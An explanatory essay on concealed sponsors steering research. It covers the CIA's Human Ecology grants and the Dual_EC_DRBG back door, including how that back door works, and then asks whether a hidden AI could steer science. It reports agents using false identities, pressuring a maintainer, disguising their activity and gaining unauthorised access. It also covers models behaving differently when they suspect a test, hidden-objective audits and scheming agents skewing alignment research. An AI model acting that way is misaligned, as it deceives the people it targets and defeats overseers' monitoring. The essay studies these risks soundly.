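Attribution, or establishing who is behind a suspicious pattern, takes different evidence from noticing the pattern. Bruce Spiegelman could tell that something was wrong with the Greek obesity paper, but not who had sent it. Hardly anyone in psychology had noticed anything wrong when records revealed that the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had secretly paid for a good deal of the field's research. Cryptographers described a suspicious feature in a random-number generator from the US National Security Agency (NSA) six years before leaked documents suggested that the agency had put it there on purpose.

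### The Society for the Investigation of Human Ecology

After the Korean War, the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, asked Harold Wolff, a neurologist at Cornell, to study how Communist governments "brainwashed" prisoners. In 1955 Wolff incorporated his study group as the Society for the Investigation of Human Ecology, and the CIA then used it to pass money to researchers elsewhere. The Society became part of MKULTRA, a CIA programme on controlling human behaviour whose worst projects gave people LSD without their knowledge. According to Marks's *The Search for the Manchurian Candidate*, the Society spent up to $400,000 a year on research.

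The CIA wanted the Society to pass for an ordinary foundation, so it recruited eminent board members and cut the formal link with Cornell. It also made "cover grants", such as $700 for a study of skulls, only to make the Society look genuine. According to a CIA document, a $26,000 grant to the London psychologist H. J. Eysenck had no immediate relevance to the agency's needs but would "lend prestige". The Society also had proposals reviewed. Edgar Schein, a social psychologist at MIT, told Greenfield (*CIA's Behavior Caper*, 1977) that he had judged their scientific merit.

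Wolff and his Cornell colleague Lawrence Hinkle knew about the CIA's involvement. Schein knew the money came from the government. The psychotherapist Carl Rogers, who sat on the board, thought it came from intelligence funds and saw keeping the secret as part of his duty. Most grant recipients did not know where the money came from. The Society's director, James Monroe, told Muzafer and Carolyn Sherif, who were studying teenage gangs, that the donors were rich New York doctors and Texas millionaires avoiding tax.

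Accounts differ on how the Society came into contact with Charles Osgood, who studied the feelings that people in different cultures attach to words. Marks says Osgood wrote to the CIA for support and the Society then contacted him. Greenfield reports that another psychologist suggested the Society to Osgood, and that his university told him in October 1977 about the CIA's role. Osgood also learned from the files that the CIA had decided to fund his project months before he approached the Society.

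The sociologist Jay Schulman was useful to the CIA because he didn't know it was behind his research. In 1957 the Society paid him to interview Hungarians who had fled to western Europe after the previous year's revolution. Many were Marxists who would probably have refused to talk to the CIA, and Schulman says he would have refused to work for it. When he wanted to use the interviews for his doctoral thesis, the Columbia sociologist Robert Lynd rejected the idea, saying that any such study was bound to be tainted by the CIA. Lynd was right, but he seems only to have suspected it, and Schulman did not believe him.

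John Gittinger, a former CIA psychologist, later testified that the agency supplied the Society's money but did not direct the projects. Rogers and Osgood say the agency did not influence their research. The CIA's influence came mainly from choosing whom to fund, as with the heart drug companies. Rogers had been struggling to find money, and his grant of about $30,000 helped him win others from the Rockefeller Foundation and the National Institute of Mental Health. Marks believes the Society helped to reduce the dominance of behaviourism, a school of psychology that studied observable responses and neglected inner life. But he adds that "no one can say how much" the money changed the academic world, so it remains uncertain how far the CIA steered the field, even though the sponsor and many of the grants are known.

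### How the CIA's role came out

CIA officials destroyed the MKULTRA files in January 1973. A *New York Times* investigation by Seymour Hersh later set off official inquiries, according to the National Security Archive, which has published more than 1,200 records on the CIA's behavioural research. Senate committees investigating in 1975 could learn little about the individual projects.

In 1977 a CIA employee answering Freedom of Information requests from Marks and others searched every list of the responsible branch's stored papers and found seven boxes of financial records. The branch normally kept such papers with the project files, but its budget section had sent these to storage in 1970. The CIA's director, Stansfield Turner, told the Senate that the agency had missed the boxes in 1973, when it tried to destroy them, and again in 1975, when it tried to find them.

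The boxes held mostly payment approvals and receipts. They also named 185 outside researchers and assistants and 80 institutions across 149 MKULTRA subprojects, only some of which were the Society's. Turner testified that most of these people and institutions had not known who was paying (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, *Project MKULTRA, the CIA's Program of Research in Behavioral Modification*, 1977).

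Readers of the published research could not have learned of the CIA's role even from accurate acknowledgements. The hypnosis researcher Martin Orne, for example, credited the Human Ecology Fund, the Society's name from 1961, in some of his papers. The tobacco companies' research committee, by contrast, had the word "tobacco" in its name.

### A random-number generator with a possible back door

Encryption depends on numbers that an eavesdropper cannot guess. Computers produce them with a pseudorandom number generator, which turns a small amount of true randomness into a long series of numbers. In 2006 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a standard that included a generator called Dual_EC_DRBG.

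This generator uses two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve. Anyone can multiply such a point by a whole number, but working backwards from the result to the number is practically impossible. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, explain how someone could still predict the output. In the basic version:

1. The generator holds a secret number *s*. It calculates the point *sQ* and outputs most of its *x*-coordinate, leaving out 16 bits.
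2. It then calculates the point *sP*, whose *x*-coordinate becomes the next secret number.
3. An eavesdropper who sees the output can reconstruct *sQ* by trying at most 65,536 values for the missing bits. This is normally no use, because it does not reveal *s*.
4. But suppose the eavesdropper knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. Multiplying *sQ* by *d* gives *d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*, and therefore the next secret number and all later output.

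Whoever chose the two points could easily have kept *d*, and nobody else could feasibly calculate it.

The standard's named authors, Elaine Barker and John Kelsey, both worked at NIST, and none of the documents published at the time identified the NSA as the source. In an internal draft of a related standard, Kelsey wrote that he had reached "the limit of my competence" and asked others, including "one of the NSA guys", to check the text. In October 2004 he asked Don Johnson, who had presented the generator at a workshop, where *Q* came from. Johnson replied that there was another way to generate it, which would have made it much harder for the designers to know *d*. But he wrote that the NSA had "kyboshed this idea" and that he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. Kelsey said years later that he had not understood why this mattered.

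By January 2005 two other people, at the Canadian company Certicom, had worked out the back door, which they described in a patent application that went largely unnoticed. Niels Ferguson of Microsoft reported the problem to another standards body, ANSI, that year. In 2006 academics in Norway and the Netherlands separately showed that the generator's numbers were biased. NIST still included the generator in the standard.

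Ferguson and his colleague Dan Shumow made the problem widely known in a short talk at a cryptography conference in August 2007. They showed what someone who had *d* could do, but not that anyone had it. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?* (2007) that the weakness "can only be described as a backdoor". NIST told him that it had "no evidence that anyone has, or will ever have" the secret numbers and would not withdraw the algorithm. Outsiders could hardly provide that evidence, because only someone who had *d* could demonstrate having it. NIST could have generated a new *Q* without first deciding whether the NSA was guilty.

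Dozens of commercial software libraries included the generator, and the company RSA Security had made it the default in one of its own, while most cryptographers assumed that the criticism had ended its use.

### What the leak established

In September 2013 *The New York Times* reported that classified memos leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. That December Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that made the generator the default. Soon after the leak, NIST recommended against using the generator, according to Route Fifty's *Suspect NIST crypto standard long thought to have a back door* (2013). It withdrew its support in April 2014, according to FCW's *Panel recommends NIST declare independence from NSA* (2014).

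The evidence is stronger for some parts of the accusation than for others. The mathematics proves that whoever chose the points could have kept a key. The NSA almost certainly chose them, since Kelsey reports that the agency said it had generated them "in a secure, classified way". The leaked memos are strong evidence that it did so to spy, but the key has never become public.

Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, said in 2014 that the agency wanted the generator for its own use and expected nobody else to choose something so slow. This innocent explanation fits badly with the reported payment to RSA. The rules also denied government certification to anyone who replaced the NSA's points with their own, although George says the agency did not object to other points.

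George also said that nobody had shown the attack working in real life. Bernstein and colleagues, with other researchers, had just come close to doing so. They put points with a known *d* into several real products and could then break an encrypted connection from one RSA product in under three seconds. So the back door works for anyone with the key, though the experiment cannot show that the NSA used it.

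In *The strange story of "Extended Random"*, the cryptographer Matthew Green says investigators of such cases have to look for "patterns of unlikely coincidences", because "You don't get a Snowden every day." One such coincidence is a 2007 revision of the standard, which was officially meant to protect earlier output if someone stole the generator's secret number, but also repaired the back door in cases where it had stopped working. Project Bullrun, a website on the affair, lists many such events that a deliberate attack could explain, but describes such an attack only as "possible". A list like this is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who already suspect an attack choose what goes on it.

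NIST never held a formal investigation, but its advisers later examined how the generator had got into the standard. In *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), they blamed procedural weaknesses and said that NIST must be able to assess the NSA's advice and reject it. Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find* reports that experts also blamed a lack of expertise at NIST and too much trust in the NSA. Outside reviewers had found real faults before NIST published the standard, but NIST relied on the NSA's own specialists to judge the mathematics.

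### Routes of exposure

The table compares these two cases with others from earlier sections. Times run from the start of the activity, or from publication where there was a single paper.

| Case | How it came out | Years to exposure | Did this show who was responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The CIA's Human Ecology grants | Financial records found after Freedom of Information requests | 22 (1955 to 1977) | Yes |
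| Glyphosate review | Court documents | 17 (2000 to 2017) | Largely, though people dispute how much Monsanto wrote |
| Wyeth's hormone articles | Court documents | 7 to 13 (1997–2003 to an analysis in 2010) | Yes |
| Dual_EC_DRBG: the weakness | Cryptographers' analysis | 3 (2004 to 2007) | No |
| Dual_EC_DRBG: the apparent intent | An insider's leak | 9 (2004 to 2013) | Very probably |
| *PLOS ONE* editors who handled one another's papers | Statistics on public records | 2 to 5 (2020–2023 to 2025) | No, not whether anyone organised them |
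| Dog-park hoax | Volunteer critics on Twitter, then journalists | 1 or less (2018) | Yes, once the hoaxers confessed |
| Greek obesity paper | A scientist who recognised his own findings | Less than 1 (2013) | No |
| Fake papers on Zenodo | Researchers searching for names that AI models favour | Less than 1 (2026) | No |

People working from public material found problems within about five years, but could prove who was responsible only in the hoax. The sponsors' own records identified them, usually much later. Few insiders came forward. Hinkle, for example, worked alongside Schulman's team without mentioning the CIA, and told Greenfield he had signed a secrecy agreement.

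These cases are too few and too varied to give a typical delay, and the figures depend on where one starts counting. The delay for Dual_EC_DRBG would be seven years instead of nine if counted from NIST's standard.

### Most people a good test flags may be innocent

Suppose an investigator tests all 10,000 researchers in a field, 20 of whom are proxies. The test catches 90% of proxies and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It therefore flags 18 proxies and about 100 of the 9,980 honest researchers, so only about 15% of the people it flags are proxies.

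The same calculation with odds makes it easier to add more evidence. Before the test, the odds that a given researcher is a proxy are 20 to 9,980, or 1 to 499. The rule for updating them is:

new odds = old odds × (chance of a flag for a proxy ÷ chance of a flag for an honest researcher)

A flag multiplies the odds by 0.90 ÷ 0.01 = 90, which raises them to 90 to 499, or a 15% chance that the person is a proxy. If a second, independent test of the same quality also flags the person, the odds rise to 8,100 to 499, or a 94% chance. The two tests together would flag about 16 proxies and one honest researcher, and miss four proxies.

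The tests must be independent, meaning that an honest person who fails one is no more likely than other honest people to fail the other. Suppose one test flags people who cite one another unusually often and the other flags people who bid to review one another's papers. Honest specialists in a small subject do both. If half the honest researchers flagged by the first test also fail the second, about 50 of them remain alongside the 16 proxies, and the probability that any one of those remaining is a proxy is only about 25%. A payment record would add more evidence than a second network statistic, because sharing a speciality does not by itself lead to payments.

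A 90% detection rate is also a generous assumption. If proxies were careful enough to reduce it to 10%, the test would catch two of them and still flag 100 honest people.

The total number of flags does not reliably show whether a field has any proxies. On average, the test would flag about 100 people in a field with no proxies and 118 in a field with 20. But a field with no proxies would still produce 118 or more flags about 4% of the time by chance. If the false-alarm rate were actually 1.2% instead of 1%, such a field would have about 120 flags on average. An investigator would therefore need to know the false-alarm rate very precisely, which is difficult without a field known to have no proxies.

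### What a wrong accusation costs

The certainty an investigator needs depends on the harm a mistake would do. If a university considers accusing one honest researcher as bad as failing to accuse nine proxies, it should accuse someone only when the probability that they are a proxy is above 90%. In the example, two independent tests meet that threshold, but one test or two overlapping tests do not. A weaker result could still justify asking the researcher privately about funding.

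An accusation can also be unfair to a researcher even when it is right about who paid. Lynd was right about the CIA, but he rejected the thesis of Schulman, who had been deceived. The sleep researcher Wilse Webb learned from an interviewer that the CIA had been behind his grant. He said he would have been nervous had he known, because he had visited Czechoslovakia to collect research and the connection would have cast suspicion on his colleagues there. Turner gave the Senate the researchers' names only in confidence, partly because most of them had not known the CIA was involved and publicity could damage their reputations.

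An investigator therefore has to establish separately whether someone is a proxy and whether they know it. Payment records can show that someone is a proxy, but showing that they know it usually requires letters or testimony. The 94% in the example applies only to whether someone is a proxy. A hidden actor could also plant evidence against an opponent, as with the bought citations discussed earlier, and two planted signals would not be independent.

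### The cases nobody has found

Concealment failed in every case in the table. The ten known schemes could be 10 out of 12, a detection rate of 83%, or 10 out of 1,000, a rate of 1%, and studying them more closely cannot show which is true.

The delays are biased in a similar way. A table made in 2026 can include recent schemes only if they were exposed quickly, so it makes exposure look faster than it is. If a scheme that began in 2015 takes as long to emerge as the CIA's grants did, nobody will learn of it until 2037.

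The known cases also come disproportionately from subjects where people sue, as Ioannidis's remark to AFP about ghostwriting and litigation implies. Wyeth's and Monsanto's documents became public because people who believed the companies' products had made them ill sued. Steering a debate about statistical methods would not injure anyone in a way that leads to a lawsuit. Drug and chemical companies may also ghostwrite more than others because they have more to gain, but court records cannot show how much of the pattern comes from this and how much from litigation.

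Identifying concealed sponsors also depends on luck. If the CIA's budget section had followed the usual procedure in 1970, the financial records would probably have been destroyed with the rest in 1973. Historians would then have far fewer of the names, even though the psychologists' papers would be the same.

Measuring a detection rate requires knowing how many schemes there were. Bohannon knew he had sent out 304 bad papers, so he could count how many journals caught them. An equivalent test of steering would require secretly biasing a real field for years, and no ethics committee should approve that.

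## Whether a concealed AI could coordinate researchers unnoticed

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly reported an AI system secretly steering a research field. The lack of reports is weak evidence that it has never happened, because outsiders took 7 to 22 years to identify the companies and agencies in the cases above, and AI systems that can carry out a research project by themselves are only about two years old.

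The nearest known case comes from software development. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested whether several AI agents (models that use tools to carry out long tasks on their own) could retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters. An agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 looked up the people who maintain a real open-source project, created false online identities and tried to pressure one maintainer into approving malicious code. When challenged, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*.

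The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI discovered the episode through unusual network traffic. AISI counted 19 actions outside the test's intended scope across 122 runs with seven models. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

Researchers disagree about how much to read into this. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Stokel-Walker, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She worries more about people who deliberately equip agents to do harm. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, takes the behaviour more seriously because it has appeared in several companies' models despite strong financial reasons to prevent it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation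 in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

An AI agent has already used false identities to influence a software maintainer, whose job is much like a journal editor's because both decide which strangers' contributions to accept. The agent had no specific instructions to deceive anyone, but it was pursuing a task set by AISI, and it failed. Steering a research field would take years of consistent effort towards a goal that nobody could quickly confirm had been met.

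### Three kinds of AI steering

An AI might steer a field for its own ends, and no client or employer would know the plan. Researchers call this scheming, which *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) defines as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective.

An AI might instead serve a concealed human principal, such as a company or a state, that has the same aims as earlier hidden actors but needs fewer people to achieve them. Wyeth paid its contractor at least $20,000 for a review article. In *We risk a deluge of AI-written ‘science’ pushing corporate interests*, Comerford (2025) argues that AI has cut the cost of such papers almost to zero, because one person can now produce several valid-looking ones in hours. He points to health studies that use AI-ready datasets to link a single factor, such as eating eggs, to a disease. Database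 searches found an average of four such studies a year between 2014 and 2021, and 190 in the first ten months of 2024. Comerford accepts that academics in need of publications may have written many of these, so the increase shows that the papers have become much cheaper to produce but doesn't identify who wanted them.

A widely used research assistant could also steer a field if its suggestions are biased. It needs no proxies and doesn't have to find or pay researchers, because they come to it for advice. Suppose 6,000 of the 10,000 researchers in the earlier example ask the same assistant each year which method to use in their next project. If its suggestions lead one in twenty of them to switch from method B to method A, 300 researchers switch. The bias could come from a hidden objective in the model, its developer's wishes or an accident of training.

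An assistant's lean is fairly easy to measure, though. Someone could ask it about 1,000 problems on which A and B do equally well. An assistant with no preference would recommend A about 500 times, and would reach 550 or more by chance in fewer than one in a thousand such tests. Finding 1,000 problems that experts agree are evenly balanced would be harder. Detecting a lean also wouldn't show whether anyone intended it.

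### The argument for undetectable steering

The case for worrying about a concealed AI goes like this:

1. Investigators have found hidden actors through flawed content, reused material, abnormal links between people, false identities, or documents and insiders.
2. A capable AI can produce sound and original research.
3. It can act through people who do not know its role.
4. It leaves fewer documents and insiders than a company or state does.
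5. Therefore, a concealed AI could steer a field without anyone noticing.

The first premise fits the cases in earlier sections, but it leaves out a kind of evidence that only an AI provides. Investigators can run a stored model again in the same situation, as Järviniemi and colleagues did with Mythos 5, and can then change one detail at a time. They have no such way to test what Wyeth's ghostwriters would have written in 1997 for a different client. Rerunning a model helps only after somebody suspects that particular model.

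### Can an AI produce sound and original research?

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof as correct the day after its release, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

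Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that Alpöge openly said Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". If Alpöge had concealed Claude's part, the proof would still have been correct and passed the same computer check. Such a check also can't reveal why someone worked on one theorem and ignored another, which is what matters for steering a field.

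Other sciences are harder for an AI to work in alone. Moran (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents get ready to take on the scientific method*, reports on two systems, both described in *Nature* in May, that help biomedical researchers generate hypotheses, design experiments and analyse the data. But someone still has to test the hypotheses, and Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* calls this validation the new bottleneck in science. To get sound results about fat cells, an AI would need a laboratory, with technicians who remember what they did and notebooks that record it. If it invented the data instead, it would run the same risks as any other fabricator.

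The second premise is therefore strongest in subjects where all the work happens on a computer, such as mathematics, machine learning and some of economics. Even there, honest comparisons can favour method A only on problems where A does better.

### Can it work through people who do not know?

People can serve a hidden actor without knowing it, as most of the CIA's grant recipients did. An AI could use people this way without being especially persuasive, by supporting researchers who already held the views it favoured, as the heart drug companies did.

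It is harder for an AI to become someone's funder or employer. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) describes RentAHuman, a site where AI agents post tasks, choose workers and pay them. Landes's *Rent-a-Human* reports that in its early days the site claimed more than 70,000 registered people, but researchers could find only 83 visible profiles. A $40 errand to the post office attracted 30 applicants but remained undone.

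Steering science covertly would also be harder than hiring people to run errands. Workers on RentAHuman know that their customer may be an AI, while a concealed AI's proxies must believe that they are dealing with a person or an institution. No legal system recognises an AI as a person, as JURIST points out, so an AI could not sign a grant agreement with a university in its own name. It would need a person or a registered organisation to sign, which would create a potential witness and expose the AI to the check that caught most invented scientists, a call to the supposed employer.

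An AI that gives only ideas and encouragement could avoid all this. A theorist might exchange emails for a year with a helpful correspondent who never asks for money or a meeting. Project Rachel's invented author received an invitation to review from an editor who apparently did not know she was an AI, so a short email exchange is possible. No AI is publicly known to have kept up such a relationship with a scientist for years.

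The third premise is therefore well supported for an AI with a human principal, who can set up the foundation and sign the cheques. For an AI acting alone, it rests mainly on what the AI could achieve with free advice.

### Does it leave fewer documents and insiders?

An AI would need fewer insiders than a company does. Wyeth's scheme involved marketing staff, company doctors, a contractor's writers and dozens of academics, any of whom could have talked. An AI could do the writers' work and much of the planning. But the known sponsors were exposed mostly by documents rather than insiders, and an AI may leave more documents than a company does.

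A large model runs on expensive computers that somebody pays for, and developers often keep transcripts of what it did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how thoroughly a company can search such records. Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during outside evaluations, after the evaluators wrongly told them that they had no internet connection. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August it noticed that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan picked out. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

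Historians of the drug industry have never had records like these. Seven months passed between the fourth incident and its discovery, compared with 17 years for the glyphosate review. But Anthropic knew what it was looking for, and internet access leaves recognisable traces. A transcript in which Claude recommends method A to a biologist looks the same whether or not the advice is part of a plan. Finding a plan would require comparing thousands of conversations to see whether the advice was consistently biased in one direction, and Claude would be a poor choice to review them if it were the suspected actor.

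Logs help only if somebody outside the scheme holds them. A company that ran a model on its own computers would keep its own records, as Wyeth did, and outsiders might see them only after a lawsuit. Even when an AI acts openly, its owner can be hard to trace. In February 2026 an agent wrote an article attacking a volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a popular program for drawing graphs, because he had rejected the agent's code. He wrote in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026) that he did not know who owned the agent. Its operator later came forward.

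Unwitting proxies could also expose the operation, because they have no reason to keep quiet. Suppose each of the 20 proxies has a 5% chance each year of mentioning their sponsor to someone who then investigates. If the chances are independent, the probability that nobody does so in five years is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If the chance is only 1% a year, the probability rises to about 37%. The CIA's experience suggests that 1% is more realistic when the cover story is good. Its grant recipients could talk freely about their funder for two decades, but most of them knew nothing that would have alarmed a listener.

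Twenty researchers who took their ideas from one model might also write similar papers. Some models reuse the same invented names, for example, and an investigator might recognise a shared style or set of references. But honest researchers use the same models. If 60% of the honest researchers in a field of 10,000 work with the model in question, a perfect test for its influence would flag all 20 proxies along with 5,988 other people. A flagged researcher would have a 0.33% chance of being a proxy, compared with 0.2% for someone picked at random.

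The fourth premise is half right. A concealed AI would have fewer colleagues who could expose it, but it could leave a far more complete record with whoever runs the computers. The model's developer would be best placed to notice it, rather than the field's editors and reviewers.

### Searching a model for a hidden objective

Developers can also examine the model itself. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, describes a test of this at Anthropic. The company trained a model to have a hidden objective, exploiting flaws in the systems that score a model's answers during training, and trained it not to reveal this. Four teams then searched for anything wrong with the model without knowing the objective. Three teams could study the model's internal workings and its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth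 could only put questions to the model, as an ordinary customer can, and did not find it.

Four teams and one planted objective are too few to estimate a success rate, and the teams knew they were taking part in an audit. But the difference in access matters for a research field, because a journal editor who suspects an AI is behind a run of papers has at best the fourth team's access, and may not know which model to question.

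An audit of a model's objectives would also miss an AI that has no objectives of its own. A model that helps a company promote method A may be following the company's instructions, as it would any other user's. Its training would contain nothing about A, and the evidence would be in the company's requests.

Newer models complicate audits because they often suspect they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) describes the institute's pre-release tests of models. In 96% of runs in one test, Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. The accompanying paper, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), concludes that many of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

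A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. Anthropic looked for signs inside Mythos 5.2 that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice, and found them in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour had changed. Test results would look better than they should if the model behaved more cautiously during tests, and worse if it treated tests as a game. Järviniemi and colleagues saw something like this game-playing in Mythos 5, and recommend treating bad behaviour as evidence of a real problem even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated.

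Suspicion of this kind makes a clean audit less reassuring. Suppose someone thinks a model has a 5% chance of having a hidden objective. If an audit would find such an objective 75% of the time and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers the chance to 1.3%. If the model behaves so differently under test that the audit would find the objective only 20% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance only to 4%.

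A test of whether an assistant favours method A may be harder for the model to recognise than a staged temptation to steal a password, because testers can ask exactly the questions that researchers ask every day.

### Narrowing that nobody planned

AI may already be changing the direction of research fields without anyone steering them. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, studied 41.3 million papers published since 1980 in six natural sciences. They trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI methods and found about 311,000 (0.75%). To measure the range of subjects a group of papers covers, they used a second model to turn each paper into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then compared the spread of random batches of AI papers with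 that of other papers.

Papers that used AI covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics. The difference appeared in all six sciences and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. AI use was also associated with 22% less follow-on engagement between scientists. Yet individuals had good reason to adopt AI, since scientists who used it published about three times as many papers and received almost five times as many citations as those who did not.

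Hao and colleagues examined why researchers who use AI favor some topics over others. Funding priorities had almost nothing to do with it. The main factor seemed to be how much data was available, which suggests that thousands of researchers independently made the same sensible choice.

The study is limited evidence about today's research assistants because most of the papers it examined used older methods that sort or predict data, and its analysis of large language models is preliminary. It also compares papers that used AI with papers that didn't, so it cannot by itself show that a whole field has narrowed. If other researchers take up the topics that AI users leave, the field may cover as much ground as before.

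AI can also broaden research. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, gave biologists structures for many proteins that had none. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) found that basic research on those proteins rose by 15 to 40% relative to proteins whose structure was already known, but they found no such shift so far in early drug development. The effects may have gone in opposite directions because AlphaFold supplied missing information, while the methods in the larger study mostly needed data that already existed.

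*How Artificial Intelligence Steers the Course of Science* (Spelda and Stritecky, 2026) describes another way scientists might narrow their own fields. Developers improve AI models using benchmarks, which are public sets of test problems, often written by scientists. Models improve most on the kinds of problems the benchmarks cover, and researchers who use those models make faster progress on such problems. Reviewers of benchmark problems normally check only whether each one is valid. Spelda and Stritecky argue that reviewers should also consider where the whole set will push science, and should keep benchmarks diverse by favouring those on which a model's score is hard to predict from its scores on others.

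Spelda and Stritecky's argument resembles the one about sound manuscripts. Every problem in a benchmark can be valid even if the selection favours one line of research, and a reviewer who judges problems one at a time will not notice the bias. They discuss uncoordinated choices, but a hidden actor could also benefit from reviewers missing this bias.

Undirected narrowing would also make deliberate steering harder to detect. Suppose a field publishes 2,000 papers a year that choose between A and B, and the share choosing A would rise from 50% to 60% anyway because popular assistants give better help with A. A hidden actor then pushes it to 62%, which is 40 extra papers. Random variation alone would typically move the share by about one percentage point. An investigator would also have to know that the share would have been 60% without the actor, rather than 58% or 63%. Azoulay and colleagues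 had thousands of unaffected subfields for comparison, but subfields unaffected by AI are becoming hard to find.

Anyone accused of promoting A would also have a good defence, because they could truthfully say their assistant had suggested it. But the unplanned shift in this example is five times as large as the deliberate one, and does five times as much damage if A is the worse method.

### Alignment research as a target

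Alignment research, unlike most fields, would be of particular interest to an AI acting for itself, because it studies how to make AI systems act as their developers intend. An AI with a hidden objective would have a reason to prefer some findings in this field to others, since they could determine whether developers discover the objective and train it away.

A concealed AI might not need proxies either. According to Bowkis and colleagues, a leading proposal for aligning much more capable systems is to have AI agents do a growing share of alignment research. These agents would work openly but might conceal their purpose. A scheming agent could influence the field through the experiments it proposed and the problems it chose to mention.

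In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, sees the difficulty of evaluating alignment research as a major barrier to automating it safely. Some of this research is relatively easy to evaluate, because experiments give feedback or formal methods such as proofs can settle the matter. Other work is conceptual, such as judging whether a safety argument holds for a kind of system nobody has built yet. Carlsmith is more optimistic about safely automating the first kind, and he hopes that doing a lot of it will help researchers automate the rest.

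A reader replying on the forum LessWrong is less hopeful, arguing that people can ultimately measure progress in AI capabilities by objective results such as revenue, but must rely on their own fallible judgment to assess alignment. The reader adds that developers can recover from a failed attempt to make a model more capable, while a serious alignment failure might be permanent. If this is right, alignment research has no equivalent of the heart drug trial that corrected cardiology, or would get one only when it was too late to matter.

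Carlsmith's distinction suggests that steering would be hardest to notice where claims are hard to test by experiment. If an AI reports that a training method makes models more honest, another team can repeat the experiment with a different model. But there may be no experiment that settles whether a certain risk deserves less attention, and a reviewer who disagrees with the AI's argument may seem only to have different tastes.

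Bowkis and colleagues argue that even research agents that aren't scheming could produce convincing but dangerously misleading safety assessments, because alignment involves many fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. An honest mistake and deliberate sabotage could lead to the same reassuring report, so outsiders would struggle to tell which had occurred, though developers would have to catch the error in either case.

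Alignment research has some advantages over the fields that drug companies and the CIA influenced. Its researchers already study deception by AI, whereas cardiologists in 1980 were not looking for a hidden actor. Those who work for developers may also have access to the models' internal workings and logs, while the cardiologists had no comparable way to inspect a hidden actor's thinking.

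## Provenance records and what each would reveal

A provenance record is a checkable record of who produced a work and with what data, tools and money. A model's logs are one kind. Science already keeps several others, and researchers have proposed more. A hidden actor will lie in any record it fills in itself, so a record's value depends largely on who else vouches for it.

### Checking who researchers are

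ORCID gives each researcher an identifier and an online record of their jobs, grants and publications. ORCID's *Moving Upstream* explains that the organisation does not itself validate what a record contains. The record shows who added each item, with a green tick beside anything that came directly from a university, funder or publisher. ORCID calls the ticked items trust markers.

Few of the jobs on ORCID records have a tick, which shows that the institution added the entry. SCImago Lab's *Institution-Asserted ORCID Affiliations as Indicators of Research Performance and Institutional Standing* (2026) counted 12.9 million affiliations in ORCID's 2024 public data. Institutions had added 316,085 of them, or 2.5%, and researchers had typed in almost all the others. Any record for Nicholas Zafetti, the invented co-author, would have had no tick from Clemson University, but an editor could have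 learned nothing from that, because most genuine jobs lack one too.

Richardson and colleagues could not find an ORCID for most *PLOS ONE* authors, so they could not identify any author on 39.8% of the journal's articles. Publishers at first tended to require an ORCID only from the corresponding author, but ORCID now urges them to collect one from every co-author.

Journals could also verify people's identities when they log in to submit or review a paper. *Trusted Identity in Academic Publishing* (2024), a report by STM, the international association of scholarly publishers, found that most publishers ask for little more than a working email address. The twelve publishers that answered its survey ranked fake addresses from services such as Gmail as the most common form of identity fraud, and fake candidates for peer review among its most common and serious uses. STM had asked for educated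 guesses, so these rankings are not based on counts.

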